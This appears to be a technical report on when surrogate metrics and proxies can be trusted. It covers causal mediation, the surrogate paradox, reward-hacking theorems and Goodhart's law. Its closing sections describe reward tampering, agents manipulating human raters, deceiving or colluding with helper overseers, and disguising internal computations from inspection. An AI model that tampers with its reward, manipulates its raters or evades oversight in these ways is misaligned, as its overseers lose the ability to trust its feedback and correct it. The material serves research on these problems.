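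The same algebra gives a rule for deciding when a score is good enough. An evaluator who has reason to think the spread is at most Δ can conclude that an option is the best if it leads every rival by more than Δ on average m(S). With c = 0.5, phoning leads by 1 and the spread is 0.5, so the manager can safely choose it. The proof also holds when D is any other gap between the score and the true average outcome, including one caused by a badly estimated m.

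Direct effects, however large, can change the ranking of options only if they differ between options. If every available course awards a certificate worth half a unit of earnings, the certificates don't change how the courses rank. But the comparison has to include every option, and doing nothing is usually one of them. A toxic effect shared by all the drugs in a class doesn't affect the choice among them, but it can make all of them worse than no drug.

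Direct effects that grow with the score are especially dangerous. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* illustrates this with lethal toxicity in cancer trials. Improvements in the surrogate can still predict improvements in survival if the risk of lethal toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, but a better surrogate might bring no survival benefit if that risk rises in proportion to the benefit that passes through the surrogate. The job centre with c = 3 is an extreme case, because each extra point of score comes with three points of direct harm.

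Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for targeting policies. A flawed surrogate index causes a loss only for customers it assigns the wrong offer, and the total loss is the average of what those customers would have gained from the right one. Errors in the estimated size of an effect matter only if they change which offer looks best. They warn that this is a risk with discounts. A discount costs money when it goes to someone who would have stayed anyway, so its true effect may be close to zero for many subscribers, and even a small error can give the estimate the wrong sign.

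### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a stricter condition holds, namely that no improvement in a proxy can make the true outcome worse. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment whose state changes over time, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. Its value, J, is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The policy corresponds to the treatment, its value under the proxy reward to the score, and its value under the true reward to the average outcome.

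Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties do not count, so a proxy may be indifferent between two policies that differ in true value.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

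The loss bound explains the difference. Rooms the proxy leaves out affect the outcome without passing through the score, so their value is a direct effect. When only the kitchen is missing, direct effects have a spread of 1. Any lead on the proxy is at least 1, so they can never outweigh it. When two rooms are missing, the spread is 2, so they can outweigh a lead of 1.

This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else averages 0.1 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot scores slightly higher on the proxy but is far worse for the owner, so even the two-room proxy is hackable.

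Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. Then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set must be equivalent. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain open sets.

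*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general theorem using small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change raises the score fastest and one raises the outcome fastest. If these directions differ, some small step raises the score and lowers the outcome. If they coincide everywhere, the score and the outcome rank policies the same way.

In the job centre example, giving the staff more options makes reversals possible. When c = 0.5 and the staff must use their whole unit of effort, S and Y rise together as h rises, so no reversal can occur. If the staff can leave some effort unused, they could spend 0.6 units on phoning and none on teaching, which gives S = 1.2 and Y = 0.9. This option has a higher score but a worse outcome than a full unit of teaching, which gives S = 1 and Y = 1.

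Unhackability is less restrictive for finite sets of policies. Theorem 2 states that any true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. In his own summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that the finite result is very useful in practice, since it essentially relies on making a small change to the true reward.

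The main objection to these theorems is that the definition of hackability is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues largely accept this objection. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies in the set, even if no optimiser would ever move from one to the other. In the job centre example with unused effort, the proxy is hackable at c = 0.5, although the policy with the highest score, all phoning, is also the best.

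*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what an evaluator fears. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. If the base policy is all teaching, phoning is reward hacking at c = 3 but not at c = 0.5.

Another option is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for learned models of an environment, counting a disagreement only if the model and the environment rank two options in opposite orders, each by more than a tolerance ε. For a surrogate metric, such a disagreement requires two options whose direct effects differ by more than 2ε, so it cannot occur if direct effects vary by at most 2ε across all options.

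Under premises 1 to 3, the average of m(S) under each policy in the set, including random mixtures, equals the average outcome under that policy. The score and the outcome therefore rank all the policies identically, which is the equivalence that Theorem 1 requires. Full mediation is thus consistent with the theorem, even though the theorem seems to forbid safe simplifications such as measuring only first-year jobs and leaving out nearly all of a career. The evaluator can measure S without waiting for Y, and the score still reflects everything that could change the ranking.

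Calibration matters as well as mediation, because on a rich set of policies, a metric that averages S itself is equivalent to the outcome only if m is a rising straight line.

The theorem also limits which side channels can exist without making the metric misrank policies. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, values are linear in the visit counts, so two equivalent rewards can differ only by a constant and a positive scaling factor. M(t) and M(t) + D(t) therefore rank a rich set of policies identically only if D(t) is a constant plus a fixed multiple of M(t), with the multiple greater than −1. With any other direct effects, the metric ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order.

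## Why full mediation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a trustworthy metric

The guarantee for a surrogate metric depends on four premises, and full mediation is only one of them. Even if a treatment affects the outcome Y only through the surrogate S, when another premise fails, the treatment can raise S and S can raise Y, yet the treatment can still lower Y. Conversely, a metric can lead to good decisions when the treatment also affects Y directly, as long as the direct effects are harmless or don't change the decision.

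### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment has a positive average effect on S and S has a positive average effect on Y, but the treatment has a negative average effect on Y. They showed that this can happen with surrogates that satisfy Prentice's criterion, with principal surrogates and with strong surrogates. A strong surrogate fully mediates the treatment's effect, so full mediation does not prevent the paradox.

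Their example uses invented probabilities for an anti-arrhythmic drug. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) reproduce the example in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. S is suppression of the arrhythmia, Y is survival, and an unobserved trait U divides the patients into two groups.

| Group | Share of patients | Suppression without drug | Suppression with drug | Survival if not suppressed | Survival if suppressed |
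|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| U = 0 | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |

The drug affects survival only through suppression. In the larger group, the drug almost always achieves suppression, but nearly all of those patients survive even without it, so their survival rises by only about 1 point. In the smaller group, the drug lowers suppression by 19 points, and losing suppression is fatal, so survival falls by almost 19 points. On average across all patients, the drug raises suppression by 62 points and suppression raises survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points. Multiplying the first two averages would give a 19-point gain in survival. Yin and colleagues note that this product equals the drug's average effect on survival when a yes-or-no surrogate fully mediates the effect and there is no confounder.

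Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, likewise attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders. VanderWeele's diagnosis is broader. He showed that the paradox requires at least one of the following:

- a direct effect that runs in the opposite direction to the effect through the surrogate;
- confounding between the surrogate and the outcome;
- a lack of transitivity, meaning that the treatment does not raise the surrogate in all the same people whose outcome the surrogate improves.

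Only a direct effect is a side channel. Full mediation does nothing about the other two.

### Raising the surrogate in the wrong people

The reversal can also occur with less extreme probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of the people eligible for a job-training course are students and 40 percent are apprentices. S is having a job after one year, and Y is later earnings, in units of $10,000 relative to some baseline. The course puts the students into jobs, but a student who takes a job that early leaves college and later earns one unit less. The apprentices have a job after one year with or without the course, and having one adds three units to their later earnings.

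| Group | Share | S without course | S with course | Y without course | Y with course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Apprentices | 40% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The course raises S by 0.6 on average. Moving everyone from no job to a job would raise average earnings by 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. But the course lowers average earnings by 0.6.

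Full mediation holds here, because the course affects earnings only through the early job. The response function m(s) is the same with and without the course, and it rises from m(0) = 0 to m(1) = 0.6. The course lowers nobody's S. The premise that there is no surrogate-outcome confounder fails, because being a student or an apprentice influences whether someone has a job after a year and determines how that job affects later earnings. A randomised trial would put equal shares of students in both arms, but everyone whose S the course changed would still be a student.

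An evaluator with records from before the course would see people with early jobs earning 3 and people without them earning 0, and would predict a gain of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Even with the true m, the predicted gain is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The confounder does not cancel out of the comparison here, as it did earlier once the evaluator had the true m, because it now changes the effect of S instead of only adding to the outcome.

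The evaluator can fix this by using one response function for students and another for apprentices. The predicted effect is then −1 for students and 0 for apprentices, which gives the correct average of −0.6. The surrogate index allows this because it can include characteristics measured before treatment. Margueritte and colleagues point out that clinical trials generally don't accept such characteristics as part of an endpoint, partly because someone could use them to manipulate the estimated effect. The fix also requires data on the relevant trait, and in the drug example nobody had observed U.

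A metric can also match a treatment's average effect on Y without being trustworthy. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, an analyst can rescale any single variable that the treatment affects so that the average effect on that variable equals the average effect on Y. In the course example, −S already matches, because the course changes both −S and earnings by −0.6. But a scheme that found early jobs for apprentices who lacked them would lower −S and raise earnings. Agreement on one treatment is therefore weak evidence that a metric will work for another.

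### A higher average score can hide a loss

Even without confounding, the average of S can mislead. Suppose S is the number of qualifications a trainee passes, and later earnings depend on the course only through that number. The first qualification opens most jobs and further ones add little, so m(0) = 0, m(1) = 10 and m(3) = 12. On the standard course, everyone passes one. On a more ambitious course, half the trainees pass three and half pass none, purely by chance.

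The ambitious course raises the average score from 1 to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 but lowers average earnings from 10 to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.

There is no side channel and no confounder, and m is increasing. But the ambitious course does not shift the whole distribution of S upward. The share of trainees with three qualifications rises from 0 to one half, but the share with at least one falls from 1 to one half. The first qualification is worth 10 units, while the two extra ones together are worth only 2. The average of S reverses their importance by counting the two extra qualifications as worth twice as much as the first.

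Scoring trainees by m(S) fixes the metric. Each trainee on the standard course then scores 10, while those on the ambitious course score 0 or 12 and average 6, so each course's average score equals its average earnings. This works if the evaluator's estimate of m still holds on average for the new course. It would not have helped with the students and apprentices, where even the true m predicted a gain.

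Ju and Geng propose distributional causal effects for this kind of problem. The evaluator checks whether the treatment raises the probability that S exceeds each level, rather than whether it raises the average of S. The ambitious course fails this test at the lowest level. A positive average effect is easier to demonstrate, but the treatment can still lower the probability of exceeding the levels that matter most.

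### Conditions that exclude a reversal

Chen and colleagues call a surrogate consistent if it avoids the paradox. For a yes-or-no surrogate, Margueritte and colleagues describe this as a mediator for which the effect of T on Y has the same sign as the product of the effect of T on the surrogate and the effect of the surrogate on Y. Consistency tells an evaluator less than full mediation and the other premises would together. It shows whether a treatment helps or harms, but not by how much, so two treatments that both help can still be ranked in the wrong order.

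Under full mediation, a treatment can harm a person only by lowering that person's S or by raising it when a higher S is bad for that person. If neither happens to anyone, the treatment harms nobody, whatever confounders exist. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines the paradox by counting the people harmed. It occurs when the treatment harms the outcomes of more people than are harmed by T's effect on S and S's effect on Y combined. In the extreme case, the treatment harms some people's outcomes although neither of those effects harms anyone. For a yes-or-no surrogate, this paradox requires a direct effect of the treatment on Y. In the course example, the 60 percent who lose from the course are the same 60 percent who lose from early jobs, so the paradox appears in the averages but not in this individual sense.

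Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so an evaluator has to argue from the mechanism that the treatment harms no one. The example of the college students shows how easily such an argument can overlook a group.

Statistical models can supply the missing assumption. Ju and Geng show that under commonly used models, including generalised linear models and Cox's model of survival times, the sign of the treatment's effect on Y can be predicted from its effect on S, even with unobserved confounders. In a simple model of this kind, with no interaction terms, the direction in which the treatment shifts S is the same at every value of U, and so is the direction in which S shifts Y. That rules out a group such as the students, for whom the surrogate works backwards, but the guarantee is only as credible as the model.

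Yin and colleagues avoid assumptions about the confounder and look for a condition that can be checked against data. Their treatment, surrogate S and outcome Y are each 0 or 1, and γ is the average effect of S on Y. The evaluator has outcomes for the control treatment, surrogate results for both treatments and a value of γ from elsewhere. Among people on the control treatment, let a be the share for whom S and Y are both 1, and b the share for whom both are 0. Let c be the share of treated people with S = 0. Under full mediation and randomisation, the paradox cannot occur if γ is larger than at least one of 2a + b and a + c.

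In the drug example, γ is 0.301, below the smaller quantity of 0.372, so the condition correctly does not rule out a reversal. Yin and colleagues also prove that no better condition exists for these data. Whenever γ falls short, some confounder could produce both the observed data and a reversal, so knowing only that γ is positive is never enough to rule one out.

### When direct effects are harmless

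All of the conditions so far assume full mediation or a particular model, but an evaluator can sometimes do without it. The average outcome under treatment t is again M(t) + D(t), the average of m(S) plus the average direct effect. With no treatment as the reference, the gain from treatment t is

M(t) − M(0) + D(t).

If the score M rises and D(t) is not negative, the outcome must improve. For example, suppose a course awards a certificate, a side channel that can raise earnings but never lower them. The evaluator can approve the course because it scores better than no course, even though the score doesn't capture all of its benefit.

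The evaluator can no longer rely on the metric to rank the courses. Suppose course A raises M by 1 and has no direct effect, while course B raises M by 0.5 and awards a certificate worth 2. Both are better than no course, but the metric ranks A higher, although B's participants gain 1.5 more. Relying on the metric can also lead an evaluator to reject a good treatment. Yin and colleagues give the example of exercise for patients with severe heart failure. It lowers the heart's output, which would look bad on a cardiac surrogate, but it may improve survival by reducing the risk of diabetes and some cancers.

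Direct effects that are equal across the courses don't change how the courses rank, but they can make even the best course worse than no course. If every course lowers its participants' earnings by two units through lost work experience, the best course is worth running only if it raises M by more than 2.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives another set of conditions, which it credits to Parast and colleagues (2024). They concern what people with each surrogate value go on to experience:

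- P(Y(t) > y | S(t) = s) increases with s, so a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome under each treatment.
- P(S(1) > s) ≥ P(S(0) > s) for every s, so the treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upward.
- P(Y(1) > y | S(1) = s) ≥ P(Y(0) > y | S(0) = s) for every s, so at equal surrogate values the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

We can show in two steps that these conditions rule out a reversal. First, we give the untreated people the distribution of S found under treatment, but keep the untreated outcomes at each value of S. By the first two conditions, this can't lower the chance of a good outcome. Then we replace the untreated outcomes at each value of S with the treated ones. By the last condition, this can't lower the chance either. The argument assumes nothing about confounders, so it works whether or not one exists.

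The last condition compares different people, so it can fail even when the treatment has no harmful direct effect. In the course example, people with a job after a year average 0.6 with the course and 3 without it, so the condition fails although the course has no direct effect. The condition can also fail when the treatment is beneficial. In the earlier coin example, where early jobs and family connections both raised earnings, people with a job did worse on average if they had taken the course, yet the course raised earnings overall. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

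They also require outcomes under the new treatment, which the evaluator was trying to avoid collecting, so in practice the evidence has to come from earlier studies. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Hsiao and colleagues on how controlled differences between studies affect such reasoning.

### Very strong surrogates

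Yin and colleagues also derive a condition that allows direct effects of any size and sign. Let γ₁ be the average effect of S on Y when everyone receives the treatment. Then at least a share γ₁ of people would do well under treatment with S = 1 and badly with S = 0. At most a share P(S = 0 | T = 1) of people fail to reach S = 1 when treated. So at least γ₁ − P(S = 0 | T = 1) of the treated must do well. The treatment is certain to help on average if this is more than the share who do well without it, that is, if

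γ₁ > P(Y = 1 | T = 0) + P(S = 0 | T = 1).

If γ₁ is 0.8 and 10 percent of treated people fail to reach S = 1, at least 70 percent of treated people do well. The new treatment is therefore better than any control treatment under which fewer than 70 percent do well, no matter how many side channels the new treatment has. The drawback is that S must almost determine the outcome by itself, and the evaluator must know the effect of S under the new treatment.

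Few real surrogates come close to full mediation. Yin and colleagues applied both of their conditions to ACCORD, a trial that assigned 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive blood pressure treatment, which aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 mm Hg, or standard treatment, which aimed for one below 140. The surrogate S was the absence of high blood pressure after one year, and the outcome Y was survival at ten years. Outcomes under standard treatment came from an earlier British study. For illustration, Yin and colleagues assumed that normal blood pressure improves ten-year survival by 1.35 percentage points.

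| Assumption | Possible effect of intensive treatment on survival | Effect of S on Y needed to exclude harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full mediation | −33.1 to +16.5 points | more than 68.8 points |
| Direct effects allowed | −83.5 to +16.5 points | more than 92.7 points |

Full mediation narrows the range considerably but still leaves it far from clear whether the treatment helps. The range allows for every conceivable confounder, so its worst case doesn't suggest that intensive treatment is likely to kill a third of patients. It does show how much of the usual confidence in blood pressure as a surrogate must come from medical knowledge and other trials. Yin and colleagues recommend that trials of such drugs also collect long-term death rates.

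### Scores that only need to rank

An evaluator with a limited supply of one treatment may only need to know who would benefit most. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, study scores for this purpose. Let β(x) be the treatment's average effect on the outcome among people with characteristics x, and let θ(x) be the score for those people. A score used for effect estimation must satisfy θ(x) = β(x). For effect ordering, it is enough that

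θ(x) > θ(x′) exactly when β(x) > β(x′).

In one example, a vaccine against a new respiratory disease is scarce. A policymaker wants to give it to the people whose long-term health would benefit most, but has data only on short-term survival. The vaccine may also spare survivors from chronic lung problems, so short-term survival does not fully mediate its effect on long-term health. The score θ(x) is the vaccine's effect on short-term survival among people with risk indicators x.

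Fernández-Loría and Loría make two assumptions about an unobserved variable L, here a person's susceptibility to the disease. Write ΔS and ΔY for the vaccine's effects on a person's short-term survival and long-term health. Full latent mediation requires that, once L is known, the risk indicators X say nothing more about the average size of either effect:

E[ΔS | L, X] = E[ΔS | L] and E[ΔY | L, X] = E[ΔY | L].

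L must also equal its expected value given X, written μ(X), plus random variation independent of X. Both average effects then depend on the risk indicators only through expected susceptibility, so θ(x) = h(μ(x)) and β(x) = g(μ(x)) for some functions h and g. The other assumption, latent synchrony, is that h and g differ in the same direction whenever expected susceptibility differs between two groups of people. Ranking people by either effect then gives the same order, so the policymaker can allocate the vaccine by its effect on short-term survival.

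Full latent mediation requires only that the same trait explains why the effects on short-term survival and long-term health vary from person to person. Unlike full mediation, it does not require short-term survival to cause long-term health.

The score no longer shows how large the benefit is, or even whether it is positive. If β(x) were always θ(x) − 0.1, the score would rank patients perfectly, but the vaccine would harm everyone with a score below 0.1. Fernández-Loría and Loría's policymaker already knows that most patients would benefit. A policymaker without that knowledge could give every dose to the highest-ranked patients and still do harm.

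A single trait is also unlikely to explain everything, because people differ in their susceptibility, their chance of catching the disease and the care they get at home. In simulations with two and with six such traits, Fernández-Loría and Loría found that the score still tracked the true effect well if the traits influenced both effects with similar strength or tended to rise together. Otherwise, the ranking got worse.

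Sometimes the score need not be an effect of the treatment. Advertisers often target the people most likely to buy without seeing an advertisement. Fernández-Loría and Loría model an advertisement that adds a fixed amount to everyone's inclination to buy. With the amount they chose, it raises a 5 percent chance of buying to about 8 percent and a 20 percent chance to about 29 percent, so the person more likely to buy is also easier to persuade. But it raises a 90 percent chance only to about 94 percent. Ranking people by their chance of buying therefore works when that chance is low for everyone, as it usually is in advertising, and fails when some people would almost certainly buy anyway.

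In the same model, when the chance of buying ranges from 0 to 60 percent, everyone with a chance above 28 percent has an effect above 11 points. The score can misrank people within that group, but it still separates people with large effects from people with small ones. Those errors don't hurt an advertiser with the budget to reach the whole group.

### Surrogate regret

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, measure a surrogate S by the treatment decisions it leads to. Surrogate regret is the average outcome Y under the best rule for choosing whom to treat, minus the average Y under the rule that is best for S. With no limit on how many people can be treated, regret is zero if the treatment's average effects on S and Y have the same sign in every group.

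Correlation between S and Y does not ensure this. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a trait X raises both S and Y by α, while the treatment raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1. The correlation is

(α² − 1) / (α² + 5),

which is 0.94 when α = 10 and approaches 1 as α grows. The surrogate rule treats everyone, and everyone is worse off.

A budget makes the requirements stricter, because the evaluator has to choose between people who would all benefit. In one version of Xu and colleagues' example, the population consists of two equal groups, and there is only enough treatment for half of the people. Treatment raises both S and Y by 3 in the first group, but raises S by 5 and Y by only 1 in the second. Without a budget, the surrogate rule would correctly treat everyone, since all the effects are positive. With the budget, it treats the second group because S rises more there, even though treating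 the first group would raise Y more.

| Rule for allocating the treatment | Average gain in Y across the population |
|---|---|
| Treat the group with the larger effect on Y | 1.5 |
| Treat people at random | 1 |
| Treat the group with the larger effect on S | 0.5 |

The surrogate regret is 1. Xu and colleagues also define surrogate gain, which compares the surrogate rule with treating nobody, and surrogate efficiency, which compares it with random assignment. Here the gain is 0.5 and the efficiency is −0.5. An evaluator who looked only at the gain would think the metric was working, even though random assignment would have done twice as much good.

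In Xu and colleagues' equations, S has no influence on Y, so the treatment affects Y only directly. But the numbers in the table could also arise under full mediation, where the treatment affects Y only through S, if each unit of S raised Y by 1 in the first group and by 0.2 in the second. The evaluator would still need a separate response function for each group.

Xu and colleagues tested these measures on about 25 million records from experiments in which the advertising company Criteo randomly withheld advertisements from some users. The outcome was a purchase, and the surrogates were a visit to the advertiser's website and actual exposure to the advertisement. They used four machine-learning methods to choose who should see the advertisements, with budgets covering 5 to 20 percent of users. Surrogate efficiency was positive in every case, so targeting based on either surrogate did better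 than random assignment.

Targeting by a surrogate instead of by purchases lost at most 0.0002 purchases per user. This regret was described as small, but purchases are so rare that it can be a substantial share of the benefit. With one of the methods and a budget of 5 percent, targeting by visits produced about 42 extra purchases per 100,000 users, compared with about 62 for targeting by purchases and about 4 for random assignment. Across methods and surrogates, the estimates imply that targeting by a surrogate gave up 17 to 32 percent of the achievable gain at the 5 percent budget and 7 to 15 percent at the 20 percent budget.

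## Whether the metric is a cause of the outcome or only a reading

Full mediation protects an evaluator whose surrogate causes the outcome, but many scores have no effect on the outcome. For example, high blood pressure leads to strokes, but the number on the meter's display does not. If a nurse resets the meter to read 20 points lower, every patient's score improves without any change in their risk of a stroke.

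### Three places for the score in the graph

The blood pressure example gives three different graphs, depending on which quantities the evaluator calls S and Y:

- The score is a cause, T → S → Y. S is the pressure in the patient's arteries and Y is stroke.
- The score is a record, T → Y → S. The evaluator cares about the pressure itself, so Y is the pressure and S is the meter's reading.
- The score is a reflection, T → Q with Q → S and Q → Y. S is the reading, Y is stroke, and Q is the pressure, a quality that influences both.

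The same score can be a cause of the outcome for one person and only a reading for another. Suppose a ministry gives posts to whoever scores highest in an exam. For a candidate who only wants a post, the score is a cause, and it works equally well however the candidate obtained it. The ministry wants good work, so for the ministry the score is a reading of skill, which also determines how well the person does the job. Coaching in exam tricks therefore helps the candidate but makes the score less useful to the ministry.

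Most surrogates that evaluators treat as causes are only readings, which becomes clear when we specify what the instrument records. In the arrhythmia trial, S was the number of extra heartbeats recorded by a Holter monitor. Even if someone could hold that recorded number fixed, a drug could still change survival, so the number does not fully mediate the drug's effect. The doctors' theory was about the beats themselves, so an evaluator who uses the recorded number needs a second condition that covers the step from the beats to the recording.

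### Metric side channels

A metric side channel is a path from the treatment to the score that bypasses the quality the score is supposed to measure. Resetting a meter opens one, and so does memorising leaked exam questions. When the score only records the outcome, that quality is the outcome itself.

Let h be the amount that an option adds to the score through such a path. An honest option has Q = 1 and h = 0, while a gamed option, where most of the effort goes into the shortcut, has Q = 0.2 and h = 2.

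| Role of the score | Equations | Honest option | Gamed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | S = Q + h, Y = S | S = 1, Y = 1 | S = 2.2, Y = 2.2 |
| Record | Y = Q, S = Y + h | S = 1, Y = 1 | S = 2.2, Y = 0.2 |
| Reflection | S = Q + h, Y = Q | S = 1, Y = 1 | S = 2.2, Y = 0.2 |

The evaluator picks the gamed option every time. If the score causes the outcome, this is the right choice, because the outcome depends on S regardless of how S was produced. If the score only reflects the outcome, the choice lowers the outcome by 0.8 units. In that case, mediation through Q is complete, since Y = Q for every option, but the evaluator still picks the gamed option because it judges options by S.

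Real exams often combine two of these roles, since a high score brings opportunities and skill matters afterwards. Let Y = Q + wS, where w is the value of the credential. The gamed option then gives 0.2 + 2.2w and the honest one gives 1 + w, so gaming produces the better outcome only if w is above 2/3.

### What each graph requires

When the score S is a cause of the outcome Y, the usual requirement applies, which is that every path from T to Y must pass through S. The paths into S are unrestricted.

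When the score is a record, the requirement is reversed: no path from T to S may avoid Y. Let k(y) be the average score when the outcome is y, and suppose that measurement noise is independent of both the treatment and the outcome. Then

E[S | do(t)] = Σ k(y) × P(Y = y | do(t)).

For a yes-or-no outcome, the average score under treatment t is k(0) + [k(1) − k(0)] × P(Y = 1 | do(t)), where k(y) is the average score for outcome y. If good outcomes score higher on average, the treatment with the higher average score also has the higher chance of a good outcome. With more than two outcome levels, k has to be an increasing linear function of the outcome for average scores to rank every set of treatments correctly.

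This derivation does not restrict how T affects Y. A drug may lower blood pressure through the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and an accurate meter registers the result in each case. The reading remains a good metric even though it mediates none of the drug's effect on pressure. Holding the display at 120 would not stop the drug from changing the pressure.

A reflection requires every path from the treatment T to the score S, and every path from T to the outcome Y, to pass through Q. The average score is then the average of k(Q), and the average outcome is the average of m(Q). If both functions are rising straight lines, the average score and the average outcome rank all treatments in the same order.

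The earlier bound on the loss from side channels also applies here. Suppose an option's average score is its average quality plus h, and its average outcome is its average quality plus a direct effect D. The gap between outcome and score is then D − h. Choosing the highest scorer loses at most the spread of this gap across the options. In the table, the gap is 0 for the honest option and −2 for the gamed one, so the spread is 2. The gamed option leads by 1.2 on the score, so the loss is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Showing only that D is zero therefore does not bound the loss.

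### Causal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the two changes at extreme values. In adversarial Goodhart, people game the proxy. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal without causing it, so changing the proxy may not change the goal.

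Causal Goodhart is the danger for records and reflections. A record is an effect of the outcome, and a reflection shares a cause with it. Both therefore correlate with the outcome, but changing either one alone does not change the outcome. A score that causes the outcome typically fails differently. The outcome usually has other causes too, and someone who pursues only the score may neglect them or do them damage, which is called an outcome side channel.

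*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. A reward model learns to score answers as people would. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, length predicts quality, and the reward model may learn to use it. Selecting high-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no better. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a companion post to Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, defines causal Goodhart more broadly, as a case in which the causal path between proxy and goal is indirect and intervening can change the relation between them.

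The harm from the shortcut also depends on how h varies across the options. Suppose an evaluator picks the top scorer among 10,000 options, and Q follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the evaluator could choose on Q itself, the winner's Q would average about 3.9. If h has the same distribution as Q and is independent of it, the top scorer's Q averages about 2.7. If h is instead 100 for one option in a thousand and zero for the others, the top scorer is almost certainly one of the ten or so options with the large h, and its Q averages about 1.5.

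El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a metric is useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form) depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and metric. In the numerical example, h is independent of Q, so picking the top scorer is never worse on average than picking at random. The gamed option in the table is worse than a random pick because its shortcut takes effort away from Q. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, connect this work to causality by noting that a learner that ignores the causal structure of its data can end up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal.

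### Agents that can influence the evaluator

When a person assigns the score, the thing being evaluated can often change it by influencing that person's judgement. A reading from an instrument such as a blood pressure meter is harder to change in this way.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the extreme version reward tampering. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists three kinds: an agent can rewrite the code of its reward function, influence the users whose feedback trains that function, or manipulate the function's inputs. All three raise the reward without the agent doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering and proposes design principles that remove that goal. According to the survey, the proposed solutions work by removing causal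 links.

This analysis uses the causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its objectives. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) argues that the diagram is useful because one can read an agent's incentives directly from it, whereas earlier work with plain causal graphs needed additional theorems.

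Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, examine human feedback. A rater has to see an agent's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can affect the rater. If the rater's mood or preferences lie on a directed path from behaviour to feedback, the agent may gain by changing them, which Ward and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. A recommender system can get more "likes" by making users emotional, and a language model can get praise for a credible summary that leaves out the key points. In this report's terms, the path through the rater's mood is a metric side channel.

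Many proposed remedies leave that path in place. One of them, scalable oversight, gives the rater a helper agent that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. This makes manipulation harder, but the learning agent's behaviour can still affect feedback through the rater's preferences, so the incentive to manipulate them remains. The learning agent also gains a reason to deceive the helper, and the two agents might even collude. Inspecting the agent's internal computations similarly gives it an incentive to disguise them. A third proposal penalises the agent for changing the user's preferences compared with a baseline, which can give it a reason to stop the user from developing new interests.

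Path-specific objectives deal with the path more directly, by leaving its effect out of the score. Suppose an informative post gets 2 likes for its value to the user and doesn't affect the user's mood, while an inflammatory post gets 1 like for its value and 2 more through its effect on mood. A recommender that maximises likes picks the inflammatory post. A path-specific objective computes each post's score with the user's mood held at its baseline value, so the informative post scores higher, 2 to 1. Changes in the user's mood therefore don't affect the agent's score.

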